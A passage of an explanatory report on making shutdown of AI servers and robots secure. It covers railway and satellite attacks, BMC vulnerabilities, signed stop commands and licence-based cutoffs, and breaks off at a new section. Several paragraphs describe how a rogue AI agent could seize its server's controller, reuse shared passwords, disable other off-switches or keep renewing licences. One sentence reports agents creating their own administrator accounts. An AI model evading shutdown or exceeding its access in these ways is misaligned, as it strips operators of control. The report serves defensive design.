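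On the night of 25 August 2023, somebody broadcast false stop signals near Szczecin, in north-west Poland, and more than 20 trains stopped. The sender also broadcast the Russian national anthem and part of a speech by Vladimir Putin. Railway staff restored services within hours, and the railway company said that passengers had not been in danger. More false signals followed elsewhere in Poland over the next few days, and police in Białystok, on the other side of the country, arrested two Polish men.

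The designers had a sensible reason to leave out authentication. They wanted every approaching train to brake if, for example, a lorry was stuck on a level crossing, and a missing key or an expired password could prevent that. They accepted a higher risk of false stops so that fewer necessary stops would be missed. This is tolerable for trains because a stationary train is usually safe, and the driver can set off again once the dispatcher confirms that there was no emergency.

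Authentication would have stopped an outsider with a cheap transmitter. Poland was already planning to move its railways to GSM-R, a digital radio system that authenticates its users. Under GSM-R, someone who stole an authorised radio might still be able to send an alarm, but the railway could block that radio once it learned of the theft, whereas it had no way to block the tones.

Radio range also limited the harm. A saboteur near Szczecin could not stop a train near Kraków without travelling there or finding a helper. A switch that works over the internet has no such limit, so Bitmain, a maker of bitcoin-mining machines, made a more serious mistake when it left authentication out of one. A data centre's servers are much more like the mining machines than the trains. The Polish case is a better guide to robots with a wireless emergency stop, whose designers have the same reason to let anybody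 nearby press it.

### Viasat: a captured management network

Early on 24 February 2022, as Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, tens of thousands of satellite modems across Europe went offline. They used KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network Cyber Attack Overview*, an intruder exploited a misconfigured VPN device to enter the network's management section, and from there reached the part that operators used to run the service. The intruder then sent management commands to many household modems at the same time. The commands overwrote essential data in the modems' memory, which left the modems unable to connect.

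The attack cut off several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. In May 2022 the United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia. Viasat repaired some modems by sending them new software, but many could not get back online to receive it. By the end of March 2022 it had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements to its distributors. Recovery therefore took more than a month for some customers, even though the attack had damaged only data and the modems' electronics still worked.

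An attack on a management channel can take away a remote off-switch while leaving the machines running. As a side effect of this attack, Enercon, a German wind turbine manufacturer, lost remote contact with 5,800 turbines that it monitored and controlled through the satellite service. The attackers didn't need to touch the turbines, which kept generating electricity automatically after the modems failed. If a turbine had needed to stop and its own safety system had not stopped it, somebody would have had to drive there.

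A correctly configured VPN device would have closed the route that the intruder used. Stronger barriers inside the management network might also have kept the intruder from reaching the computers that could command every modem. If each modem had kept a protected copy of its original software and restored it after a failure, the outage would still have been widespread, but Viasat would probably have had to ship far fewer replacement modems.

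AI operators use similar remote entry points. NVIDIA recommends a VPN for reaching a server in somebody else's building, and that VPN becomes part of the off-switch. If an operator protects the BMC's password but neglects the VPN device, an intruder who breaks into the device may need only one more step to reach every machine.

### How an AI fleet differs

At both Stryker and Viasat, the attackers took over a central point that could already send commands to the machines, so they did not have to break into each one. Recovery time depended more on what attackers had done to the machines than on how many had stopped. Trains that had only braked were running again within hours, while recovering from erased laptops and corrupted modems took weeks.

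An AI company would have some advantages in a recovery. Technicians can work through its servers rack by rack, without mailing equipment to homes across a continent. If the company saves a copy of a model in training every hour, a plain shutdown would set training back by at most an hour, plus the time needed to restart. An attacker who could also erase the saved copies might destroy months of work, which is a good reason to store them where the server-management console can't delete them.

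Concentration also makes the damage worse, because one console may control thousands of nearly identical servers, and a command that works on one will probably work on all of them. Automatic restart can't help when no servers are left to take over the work. Stryker's defibrillators kept working because they didn't rely on the office network. A hospital that relied on an AI model running in one company's data centres would not have that protection unless it had arranged a substitute beforehand.

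These cases are better evidence about false stops than about missed ones. Handala wanted people to notice its attack, and Stryker's employees found its logo on their login pages. An attacker who wanted a server to keep running would try to go unnoticed, and could take over an administrator's account, create a few spare ones and change nothing visible. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents created their own administrator accounts. An operator might not discover that its off-switch had stopped working until it tried to use it, so operators need to shut down real servers from time to time and have somebody check at the rack that the power is off.

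## How secure are the management channels of AI servers and robots?

The intruders at Stryker used a stolen account to reach a central point of control, and those at Viasat used a misconfigured VPN device. The BMC inside each server, which carries out the stop command, also has security flaws, some of which let an attacker issue commands without a password.

### Why the controller works when the server is down

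A BMC has its own processor and runs on standby power, a small supply that a plugged-in server provides even when it is off. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* notes that BMCs also have their own network interfaces and stay reachable when the main server has no power. The BMC can therefore turn the server off even if the operating system has crashed or a program won't close.

Besides controlling power and firmware, a BMC can open a remote console and attach a virtual disk, according to Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026). The console lets an administrator see the server's screen and type as if they were in the room. The virtual disk lets them start the server from software stored elsewhere.

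The BMC's independence makes it suitable for an off-switch but also attracts attackers, because security programs usually run inside the operating system and may miss an intruder in the controller beneath it. InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* (2026) adds that such an intruder could survive a reinstallation of the operating system, a common way to clean an infected machine.

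NVIDIA, whose DGX H100 AI servers rely on BMCs, had its security researchers attack a widely used BMC firmware. *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that, after taking over a BMC, they gained control of the server's main system without any of its passwords. They could also disable Secure Boot, which checks that a server starts only approved software. An attacker who controls the BMC can therefore choose what software the server runs, as well as turn the server on or off.

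### IPMI and Redfish

Administrators send commands to BMCs through two main protocols, the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI) and its successor, Redfish. The current version of IPMI, 2.0, dates from 2004, but many servers still support both protocols.

IPMI 2.0 has a serious weakness in the way it checks passwords. Before a user has logged in, the BMC sends back a hash, a value computed partly from the account's password. An attacker can't reverse the hash, but can run guesses through the same calculation until one produces a match. This happens on the attacker's own computers, so the BMC records no failed logins that could trigger an account lockout.

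The length of the password and the variety of its characters then determine how long an attacker needs to guess it. Techzine's *Old IPMI vulnerability affects over 24,000 servers* reports that the server maker Supermicro ships machines with passwords of ten capital letters, which allows about 141 trillion combinations. At an assumed rate of ten billion guesses a second, an attacker could try them all in under four hours. At the same rate, trying every combination for a random 16-character password of digits, capitals and lowercase letters would take about 150 billion years.

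Redfish avoids this weakness. It uses HTTPS, the encrypted connection that protects ordinary websites, and the BMC doesn't send anything computed from the password to anyone who hasn't logged in. IPMI 2.0 can also encrypt its traffic, but runZero reports that research in 2013 found a mode, Cipher Zero, that let users bypass authentication. Redfish's encryption helps only if the administrator's software checks the BMC's certificate, and NVIDIA's example commands turned that check off. An operator who adopts Redfish but leaves IPMI running is still exposed to IPMI's weakness.

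Researchers have known about the leaking hashes since 2013. On 6 May 2026 the security firm Lava scanned the public internet and found 36,872 addresses that answered IPMI requests. About two-thirds of them (24,650) gave out password-derived data before login. BTW Media reports that Lava matched 2,340 responses from named accounts to common passwords. It also recovered the factory passwords of two modern Supermicro systems at an unnamed company that rents out GPUs, the chips used for AI. Lava did not log in, and the company later fixed the exposure.

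The scan counted addresses rather than servers, and only addresses open to the internet, so it would not include a carefully run AI cluster. The cluster's BMCs may still use the same protocol on a private network, where an intruder could exploit the same weakness.

### CVE-2024-54085

Many server makers buy their BMC firmware from one American company, AMI. In March 2025 the firmware-security firm Eclypsium disclosed a flaw (CVE-2024-54085) in AMI's MegaRAC firmware. The Hacker News (2025) gives its severity as 10.0, the highest possible score.

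NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, classifies the flaw as an "authentication bypass by spoofing", in which an attacker makes a request look as if it came from a trusted source and the software skips the normal check. The Stack reports that the attacker could then create a new administrator account without credentials. The weakness was in AMI's Redfish software, so moving from IPMI to Redfish would not have protected an operator.

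SecurityWeek lists HPE, Asus, ASRock and Lenovo among the makers with affected products. The Stack's longer list includes Gigabyte, NetApp and Siemens. According to NVD, the flaw affects MegaRAC SP-X 12 and 13 and was fixed in versions 12.7 and 13.5.

An intruder could control the server remotely, install ransomware, alter its firmware or "brick" parts of the motherboard (damage them so badly that they no longer work). Bricking would be a much worse false stop than a power cut, because nobody could restart the server until technicians repaired or replaced the damaged part. The flaw could also cause a missed stop, because an intruder with a new administrator account could lock the operator out.

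AMI released patches in March 2025. On 25 June, CISA added the flaw to its list of those that attackers have exploited and gave federal agencies until 16 July to address it. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* says this was the first BMC flaw on the list. Eclypsium sells firmware security and has reason to stress the danger, but it was CISA that decided to list the flaw. The entry doesn't identify the attackers or their victims, so it doesn't show whether anyone used the flaw against AI servers.

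SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover* notes that the flaw resembles an earlier AMI login bypass, which Eclypsium disclosed in 2023. Eclypsium warned then that one flaw could affect a cloud company's main data centre and its fall-back site in another region. An AI company could similarly lose both its main and reserve clusters if they use the same BMC firmware.

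### More flaws, from more makers

The NVIDIA team found 18 vulnerabilities in AMI's firmware and wrote working attacks for nine of them, including one that worked before login. The firmware also lacked several of modern software's standard protections against memory errors, which made the attacks easier to write. AMI patched the flaws after NVIDIA reported them.

Two flaws in Supermicro BMCs, disclosed in 2025, could let intruders install malware that is hard to remove. Ars Technica's *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware* quotes a researcher at Binarly, which found the flaws, as saying they affected large fleets of servers, including some in AI data centres. The article compares them with ILObleed, malicious code that attackers had hidden in the BMCs of HP servers. The code kept wiping the disks even after administrators replaced the drives and reinstalled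 the operating system. HP had patched the flaw the attackers used four years before the attack, but the victims had not installed the patch.

In 2026 runZero reported vulnerabilities in eight BMC product lines, including OpenBMC and those of Dell, HPE and Supermicro. It is withholding technical details until the makers have had time to respond, so outsiders can't yet judge how serious each vulnerability is. Because several suppliers are affected, an operator can't avoid the problem just by changing supplier.

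The list also includes Raritan, and runZero searches for Raritan's affected products by looking for power devices. Operators can use remotely controlled power strips to cut off a server when its BMC fails. The strip is a useful second switch, but it is also a networked computer that needs patches and a strong password. If the strip and the BMC share a flaw or a login, an attacker may be able to disable both.

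### Keeping an AI workload away from its own controller

An AI agent might attack a BMC from inside the BMC's own server, a danger known since at least 2018. *The Unbearable Lightness of BMC*, a white paper from that year, concluded that in most deployments at the time, an attacker with administrator rights on a server could take over its BMC without credentials, even if the BMC was fully patched. The attacker could then use the management network to get into the server of any other BMC that had a flaw or a known password. An attacker could also exploit CVE-2024-54085 from inside a server, through the internal link between the server and its BMC.

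Suppose a company runs an AI agent with administrator rights on one of 500 servers, and all 500 BMCs use the same password. If the agent takes over its own server's BMC and learns that password, it can log in to the other 499. It could then turn off those servers, or change the BMC passwords so that nobody else can. If every BMC has a different password and the network blocks traffic between controllers, the agent gains control of only its own server's BMC. The operator loses one off-switch and would have to use a power strip or send somebody to the rack to turn that server off.

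The surest defence is to leave no path from the workload to the controller. Operators can disable the internal link if they don't need it, and deny the agent administrator rights on the server. Disabling the link is less convenient, because administrators may use it to update firmware or check the hardware's condition.

Cloud companies often leave a path open to their servers' management channels. Between April and July 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis tested 32 clusters from 25 companies that rent out GPUs. The companies had lent it the clusters for a published ranking, so they had good reason to present them well. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) lists BMC networks that customers could reach among the faults found. Such openings had helped the researchers see information about other customers on shared equipment. Nanos and colleagues say that every provider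 they notified either confirmed a fix in writing or let them verify it.

Many AI servers have a second small computer on the network card. These cards, NVIDIA's BlueField line, have their own processors and operating system, and providers use them to run the firewalls that separate customers. In the default mode, an administrator of the server can reach the card's processors. NVIDIA designed this mode assuming that the administrator is trustworthy, but a customer who rents a whole server is usually its administrator. Nanos and colleagues checked only a handful of providers and found this access open on at least one host.

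An off-switch might isolate a server by ordering the card to cut the server's network connection, but an agent that controlled the card could restore the connection. Changes to the card also survive when the provider erases the server for its next customer. NVIDIA offers a "zero-trust" mode that closes this path to the card, and Nanos and colleagues also advise providers to reinstall the card's software between customers.

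### Networks, passwords, firmware and logs

Almost every source first recommends a separate management network, because attackers can't exploit most BMC flaws without reaching the BMC. The network should accept connections only from a few administrative machines and, as in the example above, block BMCs from contacting one another. But runZero warns that some of the flaws it found may let attackers cross the barriers between networks. A BMC is connected to both the management network and its server, so an attacker who takes control of it can use it to move between them. Operators therefore need to secure the BMCs as well.

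Giving each BMC its own password limits what an attacker gains by stealing one. Lava found that stolen logins often work on several management interfaces in the same environment. But separate passwords don't protect against someone who has taken over the management console.

Signed firmware protects against lasting infection because the BMC refuses to install any version without the vendor's valid signature. This protection fails if the code that checks signatures has a flaw. A signature also proves only who released the firmware, not that it is safe, and the vulnerable versions of MegaRAC came from AMI itself. Operators also have to install patches, which reach them slowly because AMI sends its fixes to server makers, who then prepare their own updates.

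Advance warning of a flaw can help providers patch it sooner. Chamorro and Weekly describe in *Cloudflare's approach to handling BMC vulnerabilities* how a vendor told the internet company Cloudflare about critical flaws in BMC software that it used. Nanos and colleagues advise GPU providers to join an NVIDIA programme that shares flaws with members before publication. Attackers can also read public notices, so a provider that starts preparing its patch on the day of publication is already late.

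Logs help an operator discover a compromised controller before an emergency. NVIDIA recommends watching for changes in firmware, settings and login behaviour. A new administrator account should trigger an immediate alert, because CVE-2024-54085 allowed attackers to create one and OpenAI's agents did so on another system. The BMC should send its logs to a separate machine immediately, because an intruder who controls the BMC could delete the local copies. The operator can also compare the power state the BMC reports with the electricity the server is drawing. If the BMC reports "off" while the rack's meter shows full power, the shutdown has failed.

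### What the SL5 standard asks for

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the most demanding public proposal for securing AI data centres, contains little about any of this. It sets out how an AI company could resist the most capable state attackers by 2028 or 2029. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the highest level on a scale from RAND. It is a first draft, dated March 2026, and no company has to follow it.

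It requires each AI chip to have an identity built into the hardware and to use it to authenticate itself to other chips before they exchange data. Each chip must also support attestation by signing measurements of the firmware it loads at start-up, so that a remote party can check them without trusting the server around the chip. The chip must reject firmware that its manufacturer has not signed, even if an attacker has full control of the server. Buyers should test a sample of chips to confirm that these features work.

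These rules would protect a model's weights from a captured BMC better than they would protect the off-switch. A chip could keep its memory secret from the rest of the server and prove that its firmware was genuine even while the BMC ran an attacker's code. That BMC could still cut the power or ignore a command to cut it. For an off-switch, operators would want attestation from the BMC too. The draft refers to existing US government standards for checking how components other than AI chips start up.

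The draft contains no requirements for BMCs, management networks or emergency power-off. Thiergart and colleagues cover only measures that companies must plan years ahead, and they expect the full standard to add most controls from existing high-security rules. The omission therefore doesn't mean they think off-switches are unimportant. They leave measures aimed specifically at misaligned AI for later versions, which would be the natural place to require a barrier between a workload and its controller.

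One of the draft's main protections is that the protected network must have no connection to outside networks, although it may link several sites and offices. An administrator at one of those offices could still send a stop command, but a regulator or an employee at home could not send one directly. They would have to reach somebody inside, and the operator would need people there at all hours who could act on the request. The isolation makes it very difficult to trigger a false stop from the internet, but it increases the risk that a needed stop won't happen.

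### Robots

The evidence on BMCs comes from servers, so it doesn't show how common similar flaws are in robots, but the reasoning about separation applies to both. If one computer drives a robot, installs its updates and receives its stop commands, an attacker who takes over that computer also controls the off-switch. A safer design would give the stop function its own receiver and its own circuit for cutting power to the motors, and would prevent the main computer from reprogramming either one.

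A mobile robot's off-switch is harder to secure than a server's because the robot runs on a battery and takes commands by radio. Its operator cannot unplug it at the wall or put its management channel on a separate cable. An attacker could cause a missed stop by jamming the radio, without breaking any password. The designer could make the robot stop whenever it loses the signal, but then jamming would cause a false stop.

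Cutting a robot's power may also be dangerous, because a walking robot may fall on someone and a robot arm may drop its load. A robot therefore needs a controlled stop, such as lowering the load before the motors switch off. The circuit that performs this stop must keep working even if an attacker controls everything else.

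## How can a device tell that a stop command is genuine?

A BMC that accepted only signed stop commands would be safer than one that relies on a password, but it should check more than the signature before it cuts the power. Engineers can borrow most of the design from published work on other devices. The Smart Metering Implementation Programme's *Great Britain Companion Specification (GBCS)* (2022) sets out how Britain's smart meters check the commands they receive. *A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates in Internet of Things*, by Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz, lists what a signed firmware update should contain and which attack each item prevents. Neither document deals with AI servers, but both cover devices that receive commands over networks their owners can't fully trust.

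### Building the command

The simplest signed command would contain the word "off" and the authoriser's digital signature. An outsider couldn't forge it, but anyone who recorded it could send it to every server that trusts the same key, as often as they liked, for as long as the key remained valid. Additional fields in the command prevent this reuse. The table shows an operator's command to stop server 7 in a cluster of 12.

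| Field | Example | Attack it defeats |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Server 7 | Sending the command to another machine |
| Action | Power off at once | Turning a signed test or restart into a shutdown |
| Scope | Whole server, until a signed restart | Widening an order that covered one job, or switching the server straight back on |
| Issue and expiry time | 14:00 and 14:10 | Holding the command back and delivering it days later |
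| Counter | 1042 | Using the same command twice |
| Signer and signature | Operator's emergency key | Writing a false command or altering a real one |

The signature has to cover every other field in the stop command. If it left out the target, an intruder could change "server 7" to "server 8" and the signature would still be valid.

A command can also target a group, such as a whole cluster. That saves time in an emergency, but an intruder who copies the command can use it on any member of the group that has not yet received it. British meters avoid this risk because every message names one sender and one recipient. An AI operator could allow group commands but make them expire within minutes. Each server would also need a signed record of the groups it belongs to. Otherwise, an intruder could remove a group from the server's list so that the server ignores stop commands sent to that group.

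A signature doesn't help if somebody changes the command before the authoriser signs it. Suppose an administrator selects server 7, but malware in the management console writes "all servers" into the message. The administrator then signs an order to stop every server. British energy suppliers face a similar danger, because they send a request to a central hub and get back a draft command to sign. Under Smart DCC's *SEC*, the code that governs the system, a supplier may sign the draft only after confirming that it matches the original request. This comparison has to happen on a machine that the malware doesn't control, so an AI operator could display the finished command on a separate device before anyone signs it.

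A genuine signature also doesn't show whether the signer is allowed to give that particular order. The Aerospace Corporation warns in its spacecraft guidance that authentication establishes identity but does not by itself authorise a command. A BMC therefore needs a list of what each key is allowed to do. The operator's emergency key might be able to stop the server, while a maintenance contractor's key could only read its temperature. British meters store a role for each organisation they deal with and reject any command that the role doesn't cover.

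Some commands should need more than one party's approval. When a British supplier sends a command that the specification classes as critical, the supplier signs it and a central body called the Access Control Broker adds its own authentication code. A thief with only the supplier's key couldn't produce a complete command. The firmware format that Moran and colleagues describe must also be able to carry several signatures, so that a device can require approval from parties with different rights.

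### Four commands arrive at the server

Server 7 has stored 1041 as the counter of the last command it accepted. Suppose its BMC checks commands in the order British meters use: first the target, the sender's rights and the format, then the cryptography, then the counter. The BMC also checks the expiry time.

The operator's command arrives at 14:01. It names server 7, its signer is authorized to order a shutdown, and the signature matches. Its counter, 1042, is higher than the last stored value, 1041, and the command doesn't expire until 14:10. The BMC stores 1042 and then cuts the power. It should store the counter first because a crash after the shutdown but before the update would leave the command usable a second time.

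Suppose an intruder on the management network had sent a forged command a minute earlier. The command names the right server and has a plausible counter, but the signature check fails because the intruder doesn't have the private key. The BMC discards the command and leaves its counter at 1041. If the BMC updated the counter before checking the signature, the intruder could send a forgery with the highest possible number, and the BMC would then reject every genuine command as old.

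The intruder also records the operator's real command and resends it at 14:05, after the operator has fixed the problem and restarted server 7. The target, signer and signature are all correct, and the command hasn't expired, but the BMC rejects it because its number, 1042, is not higher than the stored 1042.

Finally, the intruder sends the recording to server 8, which trusts the same operator and last accepted command 990. The signature, counter and time all pass, so server 8 rejects the command only because the target field names a different server. Moran and colleagues describe the same attack with firmware. A device may accept a properly signed update meant for a different model, and if the models differ greatly, the update will probably disable it.

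When a check fails, a British meter records the failure in its security log, discards the command without replying and sends an alert to an organisation it knows. An off-switch needs that alert even more, because a fault could make a BMC reject a genuine stop command. The operator should then learn of the rejection within seconds and try another method, such as cutting the power at the rack.

### Offline devices and wrong clocks

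A counter, an expiry time, or a nonce can prove that a command is fresh, but each fails under different conditions.

A counter needs no clock and no reply from the device, which only has to store one number. Its main weakness is that an intruder can replay a command the device never received. Suppose technicians put server 12 into storage in March, when its counter is 1041. In April the operator stops the whole cluster with group command 1050, and an intruder keeps a copy. When server 12 comes back in September, the intruder sends it the old command. The signature is genuine and 1050 is higher than 1041, so a BMC that relied on the counter alone would shut the server down. The operator can prevent this by updating the counter before reconnecting the server to the management network.

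Counters can also cause missed stops. Microsoft's *The Authenticated Command Message* describes a format in which sender and receiver each add one to their own counter, and the receiver carries out a command only if the two match. One lost message could make the counters differ, and the receiver would then reject a genuine stop. A British smart meter needs only a number higher than the last, so a lost message doesn't block later commands. The Smart Metering Implementation Programme also requires a separate stored counter for each type of command and each role allowed to send it. If an AI operator copied this rule, a vendor that used very high numbers for its own commands couldn't block the operator's.

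An organisation can use the time as its counter, so the numbers keep rising without a central record. But if somebody signs a command while the authoriser's clock is ten years fast, a server that accepts it will reject correctly numbered commands for the next ten years. Moran and colleagues accept timestamps as sequence numbers but insist that devices treat them only as numbers, not as the time.

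An expiry time would have protected server 12, because the April command would have expired in April. But an expiry time works only if the BMC's clock is right. If the clock is 15 minutes fast, the BMC will reject a command that is valid for ten minutes as soon as it arrives. If the clock has gone back to April, the BMC may accept the recorded April command. An intruder who can set the clock can cause either failure.

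When a British meter doesn't have a reliable clock, it verifies the chain of certificates behind new credentials before accepting them, but doesn't check whether the certificates are in date. It may therefore accept an expired certificate, but a bad clock can't lock its supplier out.

With a nonce, the server needs neither a correct clock nor a record of earlier commands. Server 12 would issue a new nonce in September, so the April recording would fail. However, the authoriser has to fetch the nonce before signing, so messages have to travel in both directions before the server stops. If the BMC can receive messages but its replies don't get through, the authoriser can't stop the server. The authoriser also can't sign an emergency command in advance, and stopping 10,000 servers means collecting 10,000 nonces.

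*Epoch Markers* (2026), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), describes a fourth method. A dedicated system, the Epoch Bell, sends devices markers that each begin a new period, so the devices don't have to rely on their own clocks. A stop command could name the current period, and devices would reject it once the next period begins. But if an attacker blocks the markers, a device will stay in the old period and keep accepting commands that name it. The operator also has to defend an additional system, the Epoch Bell.

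For an AI server, the safest arrangement is probably to put a counter on every command and add an expiry time if the BMC's clock is reliable, or a nonce if it isn't. A server returning from storage should always require a nonce, because its counter and clock may both be out of date.

### One secret for the whole fleet

The simplest way to authenticate commands is to put the same secret key in every server. The authoriser then needs only one key, and even a slow processor can quickly check the authentication code sent with each command. But a thief who extracted the key from one server, perhaps one sent away for repair or sold second-hand, could command all the others.

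Suppose each of 10,000 servers has a one in 10,000 chance of leaking its key in a year, independently of the rest. If every server has its own key, the operator should expect to lose about one key a year, and with it control of one server. If they all share a key, the chance that at least one server leaks it is about 63%, and a single leak exposes all 10,000. Adding servers increases both the chance of a leak and the number of servers it exposes. Recovery is also difficult because the thief can send the same messages as the operator, so the operator can no longer safely use the old key to distribute a new one.

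With public-key signatures, the servers hold no secret that someone could use to create a command. A thief who steals the authoriser's private key can still command the whole fleet, but that key can be kept in one guarded place.

British meters use both methods. The Access Control Broker adds a code to each command, and the code depends on a secret the broker shares with the meter. Each meter has a different secret, so a thief who breaks into one learns nothing that works on another. The meter calculates the secret from its own private key and the broker's public key, and the broker calculates the same secret from its own private key and the meter's public key. Both then use the secret to derive a new key for every message.

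For critical commands, the meter also requires the supplier's signature, partly so that the supplier can't later deny having sent the command. A code made with a shared secret can't prove to an outsider who sent the command, because the meter could have computed the code itself. After a false stop, an AI operator and its hosting company may disagree about who gave the order, and a signature would help settle the dispute.

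Signatures take longer to check, which can matter in some machines. Anderson and Fuloria, in *Smart meter security*, describe a standard for electricity substations that called for signatures on messages that had to arrive within 4 milliseconds. On ordinary hardware in 2011, each signature took tens of milliseconds, and equipment makers said they could not comply. A 20-millisecond delay in shutting down makes a server no more dangerous, but a robot arm moving at two metres a second would travel another four centimetres in that time, so its designer might prefer a separate shared key for each robot, or a faster chip.

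### Where the check runs

If the operating system checks the signature, any program with administrator rights, including a rogue AI agent, can disable the check. The program could replace the stored public key, change the code so that it rejects every command, or ignore the result. The check therefore belongs in the baseboard management controller (BMC) or in other hardware below the operating system, where software on the main system can't change it.

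The BMC should also keep the command in its own protected memory while checking it and carrying it out. Otherwise a program might change "off" to "restart" after the signature check succeeds but before the BMC acts. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use attack. Moran and colleagues require devices to prevent it by keeping the signed instructions unchanged between the check and their use.

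AI chips could eventually check stop commands themselves, which would help if an attacker had taken over the BMC. The chips would need to store a counter that nobody can turn back, and perhaps have a clock with protected power. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes counters, clocks and secure power sources among the components for controls built into AI chips. It describes protection against physical tampering as an open problem.

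Current AI chips are not fully independent of the server around them. Thiergart and colleagues point out that memory isolation and code verification in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on a protected area of the server's main processor. Commercial designs are also not designed to defend against physical attacks. For now, verifying the stop command in the server's baseboard management controller (BMC), with a separate power switch behind it, is more practical than verifying it in the AI chip alone.

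Moving the check below the operating system achieves little if the BMC still accepts "ForceOff" from anyone with the old password. The operator has to close that route or put it behind the same check. Some operators will want to keep a password in case the signing system fails, but an attacker would then need only that password to turn the device off.

### Commands that stop a server under another name

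An attacker may not need the stop command. Anderson and Fuloria warn that someone who wanted to black out a country through its electricity meters might use the functions that upgrade software, set tariffs or handle billing, without obtaining the keys for ordinary commands. A modern meter could support as many as 200 instructions, and some harmless instructions might be dangerous in combination. There are almost 20,000 possible pairs, too many for a designer to examine by hand.

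A firmware update is the most powerful substitute, because new firmware can make the device do anything its hardware allows, including stopping a server permanently or removing the stop function. An attacker may not even have to forge an update. Moran and colleagues describe an attacker who installs an old, properly signed version with a known flaw and then exploits the flaw. They recommend almost the same protections for an update as for the stop command above, including a rising sequence number, identifiers for the vendor and type of device, and an expiry time if the device has a secure clock. However, they say the last update for a product that its maker no longer supports should never expire, since nothing will replace it.

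A genuine update from the vendor can also cause a missed stop. Moran and colleagues give the example of an owner who relies on a feature for safety, perhaps without the manufacturer's knowledge, and loses it in an update. An operator's off-switch might depend on such a feature. Moran and colleagues propose that the device require a signature from the party that has tested the update, as well as one from its author.

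Power limits are easier to overlook. Operators lower them to save electricity or to keep a rack within its supply. If the hardware accepts a low enough limit, the AI chips will do almost no work, although the console may still list the server as running. The BMC should treat any limit below, say, half the normal level as a stop command and require the same signature. It should compare the new limit with the normal level, not with the previous one. Otherwise an attacker could lower the limit by 10% at a time and bring it below a tenth of its original value in 22 steps.

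Revoking certificates can stop a cluster wrongly or block a genuine stop command. If servers need a valid certificate to join the cluster's network, somebody who revokes all the certificates can stop the cluster without touching its power. Somebody who revokes the authoriser's certificate can leave the servers running and unable to accept a genuine stop command. Operators need to revoke stolen certificates quickly, so a long delay before each revocation would be a poor safeguard. They could instead require two approvals to revoke many certificates at once, and keep a second emergency key that the same revocation doesn't affect.

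To find other substitutes, an operator could work out what each command the BMC accepts would do if someone sent it to all the servers with the most extreme value allowed. The commands that change the clock, turn off the fans and replace the stored keys would all need protection. The operator should also remove commands that nobody uses. British meters can process only the critical commands in their specification, and only in the prescribed format, which leaves an attacker fewer combinations to try.

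### Proving that the server has stopped

A device can return a signed receipt. For a critical command, a British meter signs its response with its private key and includes the counter from the command, so an attacker can't pass off an old response as a new one. A BMC could similarly send two signed receipts, "accepted" before it cuts the power and "off" afterwards. If the shutdown also cuts power to the BMC, it can send only the first.

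A missing receipt is harder to interpret, because the command may not have arrived, the receipt may have been lost, or somebody may have taken over the BMC. The operator can safely send the same command again before it expires. A server that never received it will stop, and one that has already stopped will reject it as a repeat. To avoid confusion, the BMC could answer a repeated command with a copy of its earlier receipt.

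A receipt proves that something with the BMC's private key processed the command, but not that the server is off. A compromised BMC can send a false report, and a nonce wouldn't reveal that the report is false. Even an uncompromised device can send old information in a new message. Microsoft's *RFC 9334 RATS architecture alignment* (2025), a design note for software that governs AI agents, states that a nonce ties a reply to one request but doesn't show that the evidence inside is fresh.

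The operator therefore needs evidence from equipment that the server doesn't control, and the most useful evidence is the server's power draw. Suppose a rack contains eight servers that draw 10 kilowatts each. Stopping one should reduce the total from 80 kilowatts to just over 70, since the BMC still draws a little. If the other servers' consumption varied by only two or three kilowatts, a meter for the whole rack would show that drop clearly, but it couldn't reliably show that a single one-kilowatt chip had stopped.

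A meter on each server's own supply is a better way to check whether the server has shut down, but it has to cover every power cable. Many servers have at least two, and one can carry no current while another carries the full load. An intruder might also pause the server's work so that it appears to have shut down. The operator can detect this by measuring in advance how much power the server draws when idle and when only the BMC is on. The meter should use a different login from the BMC and sign each reading together with its timestamp.

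A low reading proves only that the server was off at that moment. Somebody could restart it a minute later, so the operator should keep watching the meter until the incident is over. If the reading and the receipt disagree, someone should go to the rack and unplug the server.

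## Should a device run only while it is licensed to?

A stop command works only if it reaches the device. If the device needs a current licence to run, the authoriser can stop it by not renewing the licence.

If a server runs until it receives a stop command, an attacker who blocks the command causes a missed stop, but if it needs a licence to run, an attacker who blocks the renewal causes a false stop once the current licence runs out. Under licensing, a rogue AI agent would have to keep obtaining renewals to stay running, while an extortionist could shut down a data centre by blocking them for long enough.

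Licences are most useful for chips that the authoriser can't find or reach. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place if its holder has shielded it and kept it offline. But a smuggler who hid a licensed chip this way would also block its next licence, so the chip would stop running when its current one expired. Engineers call this kind of licensing a dead man's switch, because it acts when somebody stops renewing a signal.

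A chip can check a licence without a network connection, so researchers call the idea offline licensing. Somebody still has to deliver each licence, but *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that physical delivery would be enough. That would suit a data centre not connected to outside networks, like those in the SL5 draft. CNAS (2024), a research organisation in Washington, proposed a security module for every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip if its firmware or operating licence was out of date.

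Designers also have to choose what happens when a licence expires. O'Gara and colleagues consider both shutting the chip down and slowing it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a RAND proposal to cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its performance. That would make the chip useless to a smuggler who wanted to train a large model, while letting an honest owner run basic checks after a mistaken cutoff. But a rogue agent could keep working slowly, which may be enough to send a stolen password to another machine. A full halt is safer against an agent, though a robot would need to keep enough of its allowance for a controlled stop.

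### How long a chip runs after a refusal

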